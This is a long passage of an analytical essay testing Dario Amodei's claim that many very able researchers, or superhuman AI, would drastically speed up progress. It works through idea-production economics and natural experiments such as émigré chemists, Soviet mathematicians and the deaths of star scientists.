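# Would a large group of very capable researchers greatly speed up scientific and social progress?

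## The claim and the terms in which it is argued

Scientific progress depends on skilled people, but also on instruments, data, money, time for experiments to run, and permission to run them. Economists and historians of science have long asked how much faster it would go with more researchers, or with abler ones. The question has mattered more in practice since AI companies began trying to build superhuman AI, meaning systems better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Such systems could speed up science enormously if it is mainly short of skilled thinking, but they could change rather little if it is mostly limited by something else.

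In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the speed-up would be large. He says that he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems on which "a large group of really smart people would drastically speed up progress". He adds that this holds especially if the group does more than analyse and "can make things happen in the real world".

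The claim is about a large group, so the number of researchers matters as well as their brilliance. It is also about people who can act, which for Amodei includes directing or assisting teams of other people. His word "especially" suggests that the ability to act strengthens the claim but is not quite a strict requirement, though much of his case depends on it. He complains that biologists tend to picture AI as a tool for analysing data that somebody else has gathered. He has in mind a virtual biologist who designs experiments and gets them done, through laboratory robots or by telling humans what to do, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

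The claim is also narrower than it may sound. Amodei does not list the hundreds of problems or say "all problems", so a field in which extra researchers achieve nothing is not by itself a counterexample. The claim is also not directly about economic growth.

### Between two extremes

Amodei places his view between two positions that he rejects. One, often called the Singularity, is that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days by improving itself and then solving every scientific and engineering task. He replies that, even for a genius, hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run. The opposite position is that progress is already "saturated or rate-limited by real world data or by social factors", so better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

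Amodei grants that this low extreme may look like a straw man. He names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised it as a serious concern, though he doubts that they fully hold it. Their own statements support his doubt. Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 conference interview that as intelligence becomes plentiful, other constraints limit a system more and further intelligence is worth less. Yet he expected AI to add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and thought that a drug that might have taken 20 years would come in 10. He thought this would transform the world over 30 or 40 years.

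Yglesias wrote in *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* (Slow Boring, 2025) that AI will not remove the regulations that limit housing supply where demand is highest, but that by 2028 concern about AI might outweigh many of today's political issues. So these writers and Amodei disagree mostly about how large the effect will be and how soon it will come.

By "powerful AI" Amodei means something fairly specific:

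- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, where "intelligence" stands for a general ability to solve problems that takes in reasoning, learning, planning and creativity.
- It can do whatever a person working remotely can do through a computer, including ordering materials and giving people instructions.
- It works on its own for hours, days or weeks at a task, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
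- It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Millions of copies can run at once, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He bases the speed figure on how quickly current models read and write a page of text. A million copies at ten times human speed could get through as much text as ten million people, but they would not make a cell culture grow any faster. He notes that the physical world may hold the copies back.

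In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei repeats the definition, imagines the country as 50 million people and says that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as a sequel to the earlier one. AI can now do some of what the definition describes. The definition includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and the economics writer Noah Smith reports in Noahpinion (2026) that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for 87 years.

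### Planes and pilots

Amodei borrows an idea from economics for cases between the extremes. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. He suggests asking similar questions about intelligence: how much being smarter helps with a given task, on what timescale, and what else runs short. People with quite different expectations have taken an interest in this framing. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, highlights this passage, and the economist Benjamin Jones opens a research paper on AI with part of it.

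Suppose an air force has ten planes, and each flight takes one plane and one pilot. If it has six pilots, a seventh puts one more plane in the air, but an eleventh would add no flights. The *marginal return* to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed, so here the marginal return to pilots is one flight up to the tenth pilot and zero after that. Planes and pilots are *complements*, because each makes the other more useful. Once there are eleven pilots, planes are the *bottleneck*, meaning that their scarcity limits the number of flights, so an air force that wants more flights should buy planes.

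Real cases are seldom so abrupt. Spare pilots can fly in shifts, which keeps each plane in the air for more hours, so the eleventh pilot still adds something, though less than the seventh did. This is called *diminishing returns*. Given years instead of weeks, some of the pilots might also help build planes. Similarly, Amodei argues that other inputs heavily limit what intelligence can achieve in science at first, but that over time it can be used to get around many of these limits, for instance by developing methods that let researchers learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. He accepts diminishing returns, and even expects them to reduce the effect of AI that builds better AI.

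In science the pilots correspond to *research effort*, the amount of skilled work that goes into a problem, counting both the number of researchers and their ability. Amodei's guess at what limits or complements intelligence has five entries:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last. This need to finish one step before starting the next is *serial dependence*.
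- The need for data. Particle physicists have a wide range of ingenious theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power buys only a slightly longer forecast.
- Constraints from humans. Nuclear power works, but regulation and misplaced fears have, in Amodei's view, greatly reduced its impact. Such constraints are *social factors*: laws, institutions, incentives, habits and beliefs that affect whether people produce knowledge or use it.
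- Physical laws. Erasing a bit of information takes a certain minimum of energy, which limits how densely anyone can pack computation.

Amodei's wording of the low extreme combines two different conditions. A field is *saturated* when more or better research effort would add almost nothing. It is *rate-limited* when some slow step sets its pace, though it may still benefit greatly from talent. For example, plant breeders whose crop gives one harvest a year can't hurry the harvest, but a better breeder chooses better crosses and gains more from each season, and a hundred breeders can run a hundred plots at the same time. Guessing the toss of a fair coin is saturated but not rate-limited, because the answer arrives at once and no amount of skill improves the guesses. Evidence that a field waits years for its experiments therefore shows that it is rate-limited, but a further argument is needed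 to conclude that it is saturated.

Cowen, in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, imagines AI producing ten times as many good ideas for drugs while the approval process gets no faster. The extra ideas would then do little to increase the number of new drugs. They might still help patients if regulators approve as many drugs as before but choose from better candidates.

### What would count as a drastic speed-up

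Cowen's example depends on what "progress" means, and the word covers at least three things. One is discoveries, such as finding that a certain protein drives a disease. Another is the working technologies that some discoveries lead to, such as a drug that passes its trials. The third is outcomes that people feel, such as fewer of them falling ill. *We can prevent progress*, an essay on whether societies can slow technology down, draws part of this distinction by separating growth in technological information and tools from things getting better.

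Faster progress at one stage does not necessarily speed up the next. Cowen pointed out to Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, even though the discoveries and technology exist and the intelligence required is not scarce. Amodei similarly distinguishes developing a cure from eradicating the disease, and he is less confident that AI can bring economic growth to poor countries than that it can invent fundamental technologies.

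"Drastically" also needs a number. Amodei gives none for the general claim, but he guesses that the major discoveries in biology would come at least ten times as fast as they do now. About tenfold is a fair reading of the word in other fields too, meaning that a year brings roughly as much progress as ten years would have otherwise. By that standard, Cowen's drug that arrives in 10 years instead of 20 is a large improvement but well short of a drastic one.

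A field can speed up tenfold by running more projects side by side, which yields ten times as many results a year even if each project takes as long as before. It can also do so by finishing each project in a tenth of the time. Amodei relies a good deal on parallel projects because he thinks experiments and hardware design involve some unavoidable delay. Parallel projects could multiply the number of discoveries each year and still do little for a patient waiting on one particular project.

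### The argument as five premises

Amodei does not present his case as a formal argument, but it can be stated as one with five premises. Premises 1 to 4 concern people and together support the claim about a large group of able researchers. Premise 5 extends that claim to AI. Because the claim covers many problems but not all, a single contrary field does not refute a premise, but a pattern of contrary fields would, especially if they covered most of the problems people care about.

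1. *More able research effort still has high returns in many fields.* Evidence against this would be fields that gained many more researchers, or much better ones, and moved no faster, or that lost their best people and did not slow down. Diminishing returns alone would not refute it, though they raise the price. If progress grew only with the square root of effort, for example, a tenfold speed-up would take a hundred times the effort. A ceiling on intelligence itself would do more damage. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Smith quotes in Noahpinion, conjectures that intelligence has an optimum, so that improving it is like making a ball rounder and not like making a tower taller. If the best scientists are already close to that optimum, smarter ones would add little, and any large gain would have to come from numbers or speed.

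2. *Able people can supply missing data and shorten experiments.* They might invent better instruments, build the bigger accelerator sooner, or design a first round of experiments so well that fewer rounds have to follow. The investor Clifford Sosin, also quoted in Noahpinion, objects that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but does not produce new ones. What would count against the premise is a record of fields with plenty of talent, money and freedom to experiment that still waited about as long for the decisive data as they would have waited without them. Researchers who only had old data to analyse would be a poor test, because the claim concerns people who can go and get more.

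3. *Social factors leave room for progress, or skilled people can ease them.* Either half would be enough. To refute the premise, one would have to show both that existing rules and habits already absorb most of what better research could deliver, and that expert effort rarely changes those rules and habits. Working solutions that pile up unused, despite able people who campaign for them and redesign them, would be the telling sign. Cowen expects the obstacle to grow. He told Patel that once AI starts to change what the world looks like, many people who see its benefits will oppose it all the same, because they raised their children for a different kind of life.

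4. *The limits that remain do not cancel the gain.* Even if able people can get more data and better rules, some steps will stay slow and some things will stay unpredictable. For a single project the arithmetic is simple. If steps that nobody can shorten make up more than a tenth of its present duration, it cannot go ten times faster, even if everything else took no time at all. The premise is in trouble if most important projects are like that and running more of them in parallel does not make up for it. Unpredictability could defeat it as well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage that Noahpinion reproduces, argue that many real tasks contain error that no forecaster can remove and that humans are already near the limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

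5. *Superhuman AI would resemble adding such people.* This could be false because AI lacks something that human researchers bring, such as hands, practical know-how, or the trust of the people whose cooperation a project needs. Millions of copies of one model might also share the same blind spots and so add less than millions of different people would. Cowen argued to Patel that very successful people owe their success to a scarce bundle of eight or nine strengths, of which IQ is only one. Patel replied that AI systems would have the other traits too, and Cowen agreed at least that they would be conscientious. The comparison could also fail in AI's favour. Smith, in Noahpinion, suggests that AI could pick up the unwritten tricks of a factory from sensors and recordings, and could exploit regularities in nature too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain. If he is right, what happened when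 fields gained human experts is a poor guide to AI because it sets expectations too low.

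## Diminishing returns and saturation: what adding researchers buys

The first premise is that additional research by capable people still has high returns in many fields. Economists can test this against most of a century of evidence, because rich countries kept adding researchers throughout. In 1990 Paul Romer published a model in which the economy's growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Under this model, growth should have accelerated a great deal. But the think tank EIG notes in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth stayed weak.

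At least two explanations fit this record. Research might be saturated. Discoveries might instead be getting harder, in which case growth would have fallen without the extra people. A large group of very able researchers would be nearly useless in the first case but could be very useful in the second.

### The idea production equation

Growth economists usually write the second explanation like this:

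growth rate of knowledge = α × (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge. Nobody can count ideas directly, so in practice A usually stands for something that knowledge improves, such as crop yields, the density of transistors on a chip, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The constant α converts effort into growth. The two exponents stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

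- λ (lambda) measures duplicated work. If λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the growth in the same year. It is normally lower, because researchers chase the same results. Several groups were after the structure of DNA in 1953, and without Watson and Crick somebody else would probably have found it fairly soon. Progress that grows with the square root of effort corresponds to λ = 0.5.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that a given amount of effort produces. Romer's model is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0.

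Ten times the effort multiplies today's growth rate by 10^λ. If λ is near zero, this multiple is close to 1, so extra effort makes almost no difference and research is saturated. If λ is clearly between zero and 1, returns diminish but research is not saturated. A larger β makes the gain wear off sooner but does not change its initial size, so a high β alone does not mean saturation.

### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

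Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) made the best-known attempt to measure how much harder ideas have become to find, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of some outcome divided by the "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Research productivity fell in nearly every case they studied.

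- *Chips.* The density of transistors has doubled about every two years for decades, a regularity known as Moore's Law. Keeping that up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.
- *Crops.* American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have roughly doubled since 1960, at a fairly steady pace. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better corn and soybean seed grew more than twentyfold. A broader measure that adds research on crop protection grew much less.
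- *Medicine.* Research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of approved drugs per unit of effort fell to about a fifth. In the mid-1980s each published cancer trial went with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one.
- *The whole US economy.* Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of about 41.

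The think tank Equitable Growth objected to measuring progress in doublings. Its *Must-Read* on a draft of the paper notes that chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so it is unsurprising that the latest doubling takes more people than the first. A doubling now adds vastly more transistors than one did in 1970, and each researcher contributes far more of them.

This is a good objection for chips. If λ = 1, the figures imply that β is about 0.2, since an 18-fold fall in research productivity is small beside a 32-million-fold rise in A. When β is below 1, the absolute amount that each researcher adds keeps growing even as the percentage shrinks. The objection does not hold for the economy as a whole, where Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3. Productivity a little more than tripled while research productivity fell 41-fold, so even the absolute gain per researcher fell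 about 12-fold.

None of these trends proves that the added researchers were useful. The recorded numbers would be the same if chips could have improved just as fast with the research staff of 1971. That is hard to believe of chips, because somebody had to design new machines and processes for each generation. But showing that the added researchers were useful requires different evidence, such as whether firms that do more research get more out of it.

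### A thousandfold jump in effort

Suppose knowledge (A) now grows by 1% a year, β = 3, and research effort suddenly rises 1,000-fold and stays there. At the old growth rate, compounded continuously, a century of progress multiplies A by e, or about 2.72. How long would A take to grow by that factor with the extra research effort?

Set A and research effort both equal to 1 today. Present growth of 1% then means that α = 0.01. After the jump, effort contributes a factor of 1,000^λ. Multiplying the growth rate by A gives the amount that A gains each year:

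dA/dt = 0.01 × 1,000^λ × A^(−2)

Moving the A terms to the left and adding up the gains from A = 1 to A = e gives

(e³ − 1) / 3 = 0.01 × 1,000^λ × t

The left side is about 6.36, so t is about 636 / 1,000^λ years.

| λ | Initial speed-up | Years for a century's growth, β = 3 | Years if β = 3λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 178-fold | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 32-fold | 20 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 5.6-fold | 113 | 26 |

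With β = 3, the same thousandfold jump compresses a century into four years or fails to compress it at all, depending on λ, because λ is the exponent on a very large number. Lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.25 divides the effect by the square root of 1,000, or about 32. A thousandfold jump produces the tenfold speed-up that counts as drastic only if λ is at least about 0.6. With a lower λ, the jump has to be bigger, about 4,000-fold if λ = 0.5 and about 16 million-fold if λ = 0.25.

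A thousandfold jump in effort can take longer than an ordinary century to produce the same progress, because effort keeps rising during the ordinary century. If effort stayed at today's level, that progress would take 636 years. To hold growth at 1%, effort must rise by 3%/λ a year to offset the growing difficulty of further progress. For λ = 0.5 that is 6% a year, or about 400-fold over the century. For λ = 0.25 it is 12% a year, or more than 160,000-fold, so the ordinary century ends with far more effort than the thousandfold jump supplies.

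β = 3 and λ = 0.25 probably don't belong together, because they imply a 160,000-fold rise in research effort over a century, which no society is likely to achieve. The estimate of about 3 for β assumes λ = 1. Effort and knowledge rose side by side over the past century, and from a trend like that we can mostly infer only the ratio of β to λ. If duplication explains more of the disappointing return on extra researchers, then growing difficulty has to explain less. The last column of the table keeps the ratio at 3. The ordinary century then needs effort to grow 3% a year whatever λ is, and the jump is always faster, taking between 2 and 26 years depending on λ. With the ratio fixed, a tenfold speed-up requires a λ of only about 0.44.

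A single jump in research effort could produce a great deal of progress quickly, but the pace would then slow. With β = 3 and no further increase in effort, A takes 20 times as long to grow by a second factor of e as it took to grow by the first, or about 72 years even in the most favourable row.

### Adding researchers has not meant adding equally able ones

The argument so far depends on Bloom and his co-authors having measured research effort correctly, which Ekerdt and Wu (2024) doubt in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. The share of the American labour force doing research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were mostly doing it already, the expansion drew in people who were less good at it, and part of the fall in output per researcher comes from a drop in researchers' average ability.

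They estimate this effect from earnings. Researchers who left research had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession are less able than its average member. Graduates who moved into research had been earning about 20% more than those who stayed outside it. Pay also became more unequal among graduates as college expanded. They fit a model of career choice to these patterns and conclude that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

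This changes the estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find. In the long run the research workforce can't grow faster than the population, so the equation gives a growth rate of λ/β times population growth. When Ekerdt and Wu adjust research effort for researchers' ability, past progress appears to have taken less effort, and the predicted long-run growth rate becomes 1.85 times as high. For a given λ, that is equivalent to cutting β from 3 to about 1.6. In the worked example with λ = 0.5, the century's progress would then take about 8 years instead of 20.

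Earnings are an imperfect guide to research ability, since companies may pay for management or scarce software skills, and the model assumes that the underlying spread of talent has not changed since 1960. A 2026 appendix to the paper adds two more kinds of evidence. Scientists and engineers in a younger American cohort scored lower on a standard aptitude test than those in an older one, while other workers showed no such shift. And inventors who first patented in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations to their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year. Ekerdt and Wu caution that later inventors may simply have had less relevant experience, because there is now more to learn before anyone can contribute.

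Even if the 49% is too high, a fall in the average matters for Amodei's claim. The historical record mostly shows what happens when a country adds the next-best people, which can lower the average without the best scientists getting worse or fewer. Amodei proposes to add very good researchers, so headcounts probably understate what they would achieve.

### More ideas without more growth

Other research questions whether ideas have become harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and examined the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth. In the first step, it found that patents per unit of research spending rose, and that a given percentage increase in research came with at least as large an increase in patents as before. In the second step,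 firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship stayed fairly steady.

According to EIG, growth slowed anyway because a downward trend affected all firms alike, whatever ideas they had. The paper does not identify the cause, but EIG suggests that ideas are spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, that the workforce is growing more slowly, and that large firms are using political connections to hold off competitors. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas have become harder to sell.

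A patent may not represent as much knowledge as it used to. Firms also file patents for legal and strategic reasons, so the count could rise even as each patent contains less knowledge. The steady link between patents and productivity partly answers this worry, but Ekerdt and Wu found that later cohorts of inventors had fewer breakthrough patents and fewer citations, which fits better with ideas getting harder to find. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since one is based on the number of patents per dollar and the other on the importance of patents per inventor. I would put more weight on importance than on counts, but neither measures knowledge directly.

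Research in individual firms also looks far from saturated. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that the marginal return to research spending in American manufacturing rose sharply from 1976 to 2018. They also concluded that research results become obsolete faster because firms compete more intensely over technology. This limits what the higher returns to firms imply about the benefit to society. If two chipmakers keep overtaking each other, each new design earns its maker a lot partly by making the rival's design worthless, so the economy gains less than the firms' accounts suggest.

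If Fort and her co-authors are right, β for ideas is small, and a country of geniuses would produce an enormous number of inventions. That would strengthen the first premise, but the country's effect on living standards would depend mostly on whatever is holding back growth across all firms, and more inventions might do little about that. If Bloom and his co-authors are right, ideas really are scarce, and a very large increase in able researchers is the natural remedy. EIG also observes that this pessimistic finding about research is in one respect the more encouraging one for AI.

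### Crowded fields

Very large fields may also have trouble absorbing new ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 90 million papers, comparing fields in years when they published few papers with years when they published many. When fields were large, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and new papers were less likely to become widely cited. Chu and Evans think that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known work, so publishing many more papers entrenches old ideas instead of replacing them.

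In *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist with more than fifty years in the field describes a similar unease and notes that most disciplines now publish about 16 times as many papers as they did fifty years ago. But citations measure attention, and a field can make progress while still citing its classics. A mature field might also publish many papers and keep citing the same classics because its main ideas are correct.

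If Chu and Evans are right about the cause, λ is low when many people work in one field and publish for the same overloaded readers. It could be higher if the same number of people were spread over hundreds of problems, which is closer to what Amodei describes, or if the newcomers could read everything.

### MegaEarth

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines "MegaEarth", a planet with about a million times our population. If one in every 10 billion people is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time, along with vast numbers of slightly less talented people. Bostrom expects it to develop new technology very quickly. In the idea production equation, a millionfold increase in effort at first multiplies the growth rate by 1,000 if λ = 0.5, and by about 32 if λ = 0.25.

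Critics reply that the number of highly trained people has already grown, though on a smaller scale, and that the results were disappointing. Ancient Athens produced Aristotle with perhaps a few hundred intellectuals. There are now far more trained composers than in eighteenth-century Vienna, but nobody can name proportionally more of Mozart's stature. On this view, each generation gets about one Einstein whatever its size, because the scientific community can recognise and absorb only so much.

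The examples are weaker evidence than they seem. People remember Athens because Aristotle worked there, and forget the many towns of similar size that produced nobody of his stature. Fame is also relative, so if a generation calls only its one or two most admired scientists geniuses, the number of geniuses will stay the same however many people do work of that quality. A discovery such as general relativity can also be made only once. Fairly simple early experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, won a Nobel Prize, while later researchers had to build elaborate layered devices to find anything new. The later researchers may be just as able and still look less impressive.

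Few people would expect the world to keep roughly its present rate of discovery if it cut science back to its size in 1700. But it could do so if the number of geniuses and the size of the scientific workforce hardly mattered. So the objection gives some reason to think that λ is well below 1, but it doesn't come close to showing that λ is zero.

MegaEarth also differs from the historical record in that history's extra researchers arrived gradually, while the problems were getting harder. Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu discuss a simple model of this in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). Every year, each task in innovation needs 1% more hours of work, machines take over 1% of the tasks, and the people this frees move to the remaining tasks. The two changes cancel out and growth stays at 2%. Someone looking only at the growth rate would conclude that the extra effort had achieved nothing, although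 growth would have slowed without it.

On MegaEarth, by contrast, a million times as many people start on today's problems at once. Clancy, the more sceptical of the two about very fast growth, points out that economists do not usually attribute past accelerations, such as East Asia's rapid catch-up, to a sudden influx of intelligence. The economy-wide record therefore has no example of the kind of jump Amodei has in mind, and λ for such a jump has to be estimated from smaller, more abrupt changes, such as the arrival or loss of a particular group of scientists.

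## What happened when able researchers were added or removed

Talented people tend to move into fields that are about to do well, so a simple comparison overstates their effect by including growth that would have happened without them. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an event added or removed researchers for reasons unrelated to their field's prospects and left similar fields or departments unaffected for comparison. Political upheavals and the early deaths of researchers have provided several.

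### German chemists in the United States

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the removal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, and it extended the order to Austria in 1938. Universities in the two countries dismissed 93 chemists, about 17% of the total, and 26 of them found work in the United States.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, asked whether the arrival of émigré chemists made American chemistry more inventive. They counted patents, which measure invention better in chemistry than in most sciences because chemical firms rely on them heavily. They compared 60 technology classes in which academic chemists who had emigrated from Germany or Austria to the United States held American patents with 106 in which other German or Austrian academic chemists held patents but the émigrés did not. They excluded the émigrés'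 own patents from the count, so any increase came from Americans.

American inventors took out about 149 patents a year in the average émigré class before 1933 and 287 a year from 1933 to 1970. In the average comparison class, the number rose from 218 to 249. After adjusting for differences such as the age of each technology, Moser and her co-authors estimate that the émigrés' arrival raised American patenting in their fields by 31%. The estimate is 34% when each patent is weighted by its later citations.

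Because the émigrés might have picked growing fields once they reached America, the study also predicted their fields from the classes in which dismissed chemists had patents before 1933, when nobody was choosing a speciality with American opportunities in mind. This raised the estimate to 71%. One possible reason is that prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising American fields. Universities accepted biochemists but not organic chemists, for example, and the chemical company Du Pont turned away Carl Neuberg, a founder of biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

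The increase came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields. Americans who already held patents in those fields did not become more productive. About 58 more inventors a year entered each émigré class than otherwise would have, and three quarters of them had never held a patent in any of the 166 classes. The émigrés' 47 co-inventors had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards. The effect took time to develop and was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s.

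The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The 31% increase amounts to an extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes, or roughly 3,000 separate patents a year after allowing for those listed in several classes. That is more than 100 a year for each of the 26 émigrés, who together took out only 157 patents of their own in half a century. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors' fields also drew a wider group of refugees, and they traced 34 younger chemists who moved to the United States. But some of these fields may have been growing for other reasons. When Moser and colleagues accounted for each class's earlier trend, some of the estimates fell and all became much less precise.

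### Soviet mathematicians and a fixed number of jobs

The collapse of the Soviet Union had a very different result. For decades the Soviet government had opened mathematicians' letters and restricted their travel and publication abroad, so Soviet and American mathematicians had come to focus on different fields. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the collapse more than 1,000 of them emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. They averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, while Americans who had been active before the collapse averaged about 7.

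Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared Americans who had worked on typically Soviet subjects with Americans whose subjects the Soviets had neglected. The first group lost output, though it should have gained if new ideas mattered most. An American whose mix of fields matched the Soviet mix perfectly published about 2.2 fewer papers over the 17 years than one whose mix was unrelated to it, a loss equal to about a third of the average American's output. Among the quarter of Americans with the most Soviet-like work, the number of very highly cited papers fell by roughly 15 to 20%. Those who wrote papers with an émigré had no such fall, but they did not produce more very highly cited papers than before.

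The newcomers did bring useful knowledge. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might help. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, knew a body of relevant work. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled.

But the number of jobs barely grew. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in American mathematics departments that train PhD students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and at the 82 leading departments it fell. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb the Soviet mathematicians, and all refused. So a department that hired an émigré usually had one fewer job for someone else. Unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991. Some young Americans moved to lower-ranked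 universities, where they probably had more teaching and less time for research, and others stopped publishing.

Journal space was scarce too. Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis in 26 countries and found larger losses both where more émigrés had arrived and where mathematicians depended more on journals shared with the rest of the world. Mathematicians in a country that received few émigrés could still lose space in those journals to Soviet authors.

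In the United States, the émigrés' papers roughly replaced those that Americans no longer wrote. Total citations rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. This looks like a λ close to zero, meaning that extra effort added almost nothing. However, if journals print a nearly fixed number of papers, the count can't rise much even if mathematical knowledge grows. The émigrés also published only about 9,000 papers, compared with about 200,000 by Americans, so total output would have risen by less than 5% even if nobody had lost a job. A gain half that size would be hard to detect.

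Established researchers did not benefit in either chemistry or mathematics, but chemistry, unlike mathematics, had room for new people. The patent office has no annual quota, and a company can hire another chemist whenever it expects to profit from the work. So λ depends partly on whether jobs, equipment and opportunities to publish grow with the number of researchers. If they don't, a country that recruits brilliant people may mostly replace some researchers with others.

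A willing government can fairly easily add jobs and journal pages. Borjas and Doran suspect that leading researchers' time is a more basic limit, because new work enters a field's shared knowledge only if they take the time to absorb it. Superhuman AI would not compete for professorships, but its work would compete for that time unless other AI systems absorbed it instead.

Both migrations moved able researchers between countries without increasing their number worldwide, so America's gain in chemistry has to be weighed against Germany's loss.

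### Dismissed professors and bombed buildings

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effect of losing professors with the effect of losing facilities. Some German and Austrian science departments lost many professors to the dismissals while others lost none, and Allied bombs destroyed only some departments' buildings during the Second World War. Waldinger could therefore estimate the two effects separately.

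Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, about four times the 0.05 reduction from losing 10% of its facilities. (A standard deviation measures how widely the departments' output varied.) The dismissals still reduced output in the long run, after the effect of the bombing had faded.

Waldinger's earlier studies help explain why. Professors who kept their jobs published about as much after losing eminent colleagues as before. But doctoral students did worse without their supervisors, and the departments later appointed weaker scientists. This fits the American evidence that the émigré chemists had their effect by drawing in new inventors. In both countries, able researchers seem to have mattered less to their established colleagues than to the people who came after them.

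The comparison with buildings probably doesn't apply to every modern field. A theorist in 1946 could start again in a borrowed room, but a particle physicist today can do very little without an accelerator. How long the effects of a loss last also depends on what gets replaced. Germany rebuilt its laboratories, while most of the exiled scientists never returned. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, study the role of physical capital, which earlier research had neglected. They open with Louis Pasteur's remark that scientists without laboratories are "soldiers without arms", and note that economists' usual advice to expand human capital comes from research on what scientists know.

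### When a leading scientist dies

A department that has expelled its Jewish professors may struggle to recruit for reasons that have little to do with how able those professors were. Studies of unexpected deaths avoid this problem. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly in mid-career. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

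*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Fons-Rosen, 2019) compared the specialities of 452 star life scientists who died at the height of their careers with similar specialities whose stars had lived. It defined each speciality by the subject matter of its papers, not by who worked with whom. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published less in the field, but everyone else published 8.6% more. The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and often came from researchers new to the field.

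Graff Zivin told Inverse that stars are "very good for science" (*The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*), so it would be a mistake to conclude that fields do better without their best people. The newcomers had also been working on something else before, so part of the field's gain was probably a loss elsewhere.

The result suggests that some fields keep out able people who are willing to join. Azoulay and colleagues found intellectual, social and financial barriers to entry, and outsiders moved only into specialities where they met less resistance. They conclude that stars tend to stay in control of their fields "a bit too long". A large group of brilliant newcomers would meet the same barriers if the established leaders still reviewed their papers and grant applications. Making fields easier to enter could bring some of the benefit of adding more talent.

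### Mathematicians who never became mathematicians

Much talent never reaches research. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé studied this by following people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. In this yearly contest, teenagers from around the world work on the same six problems.

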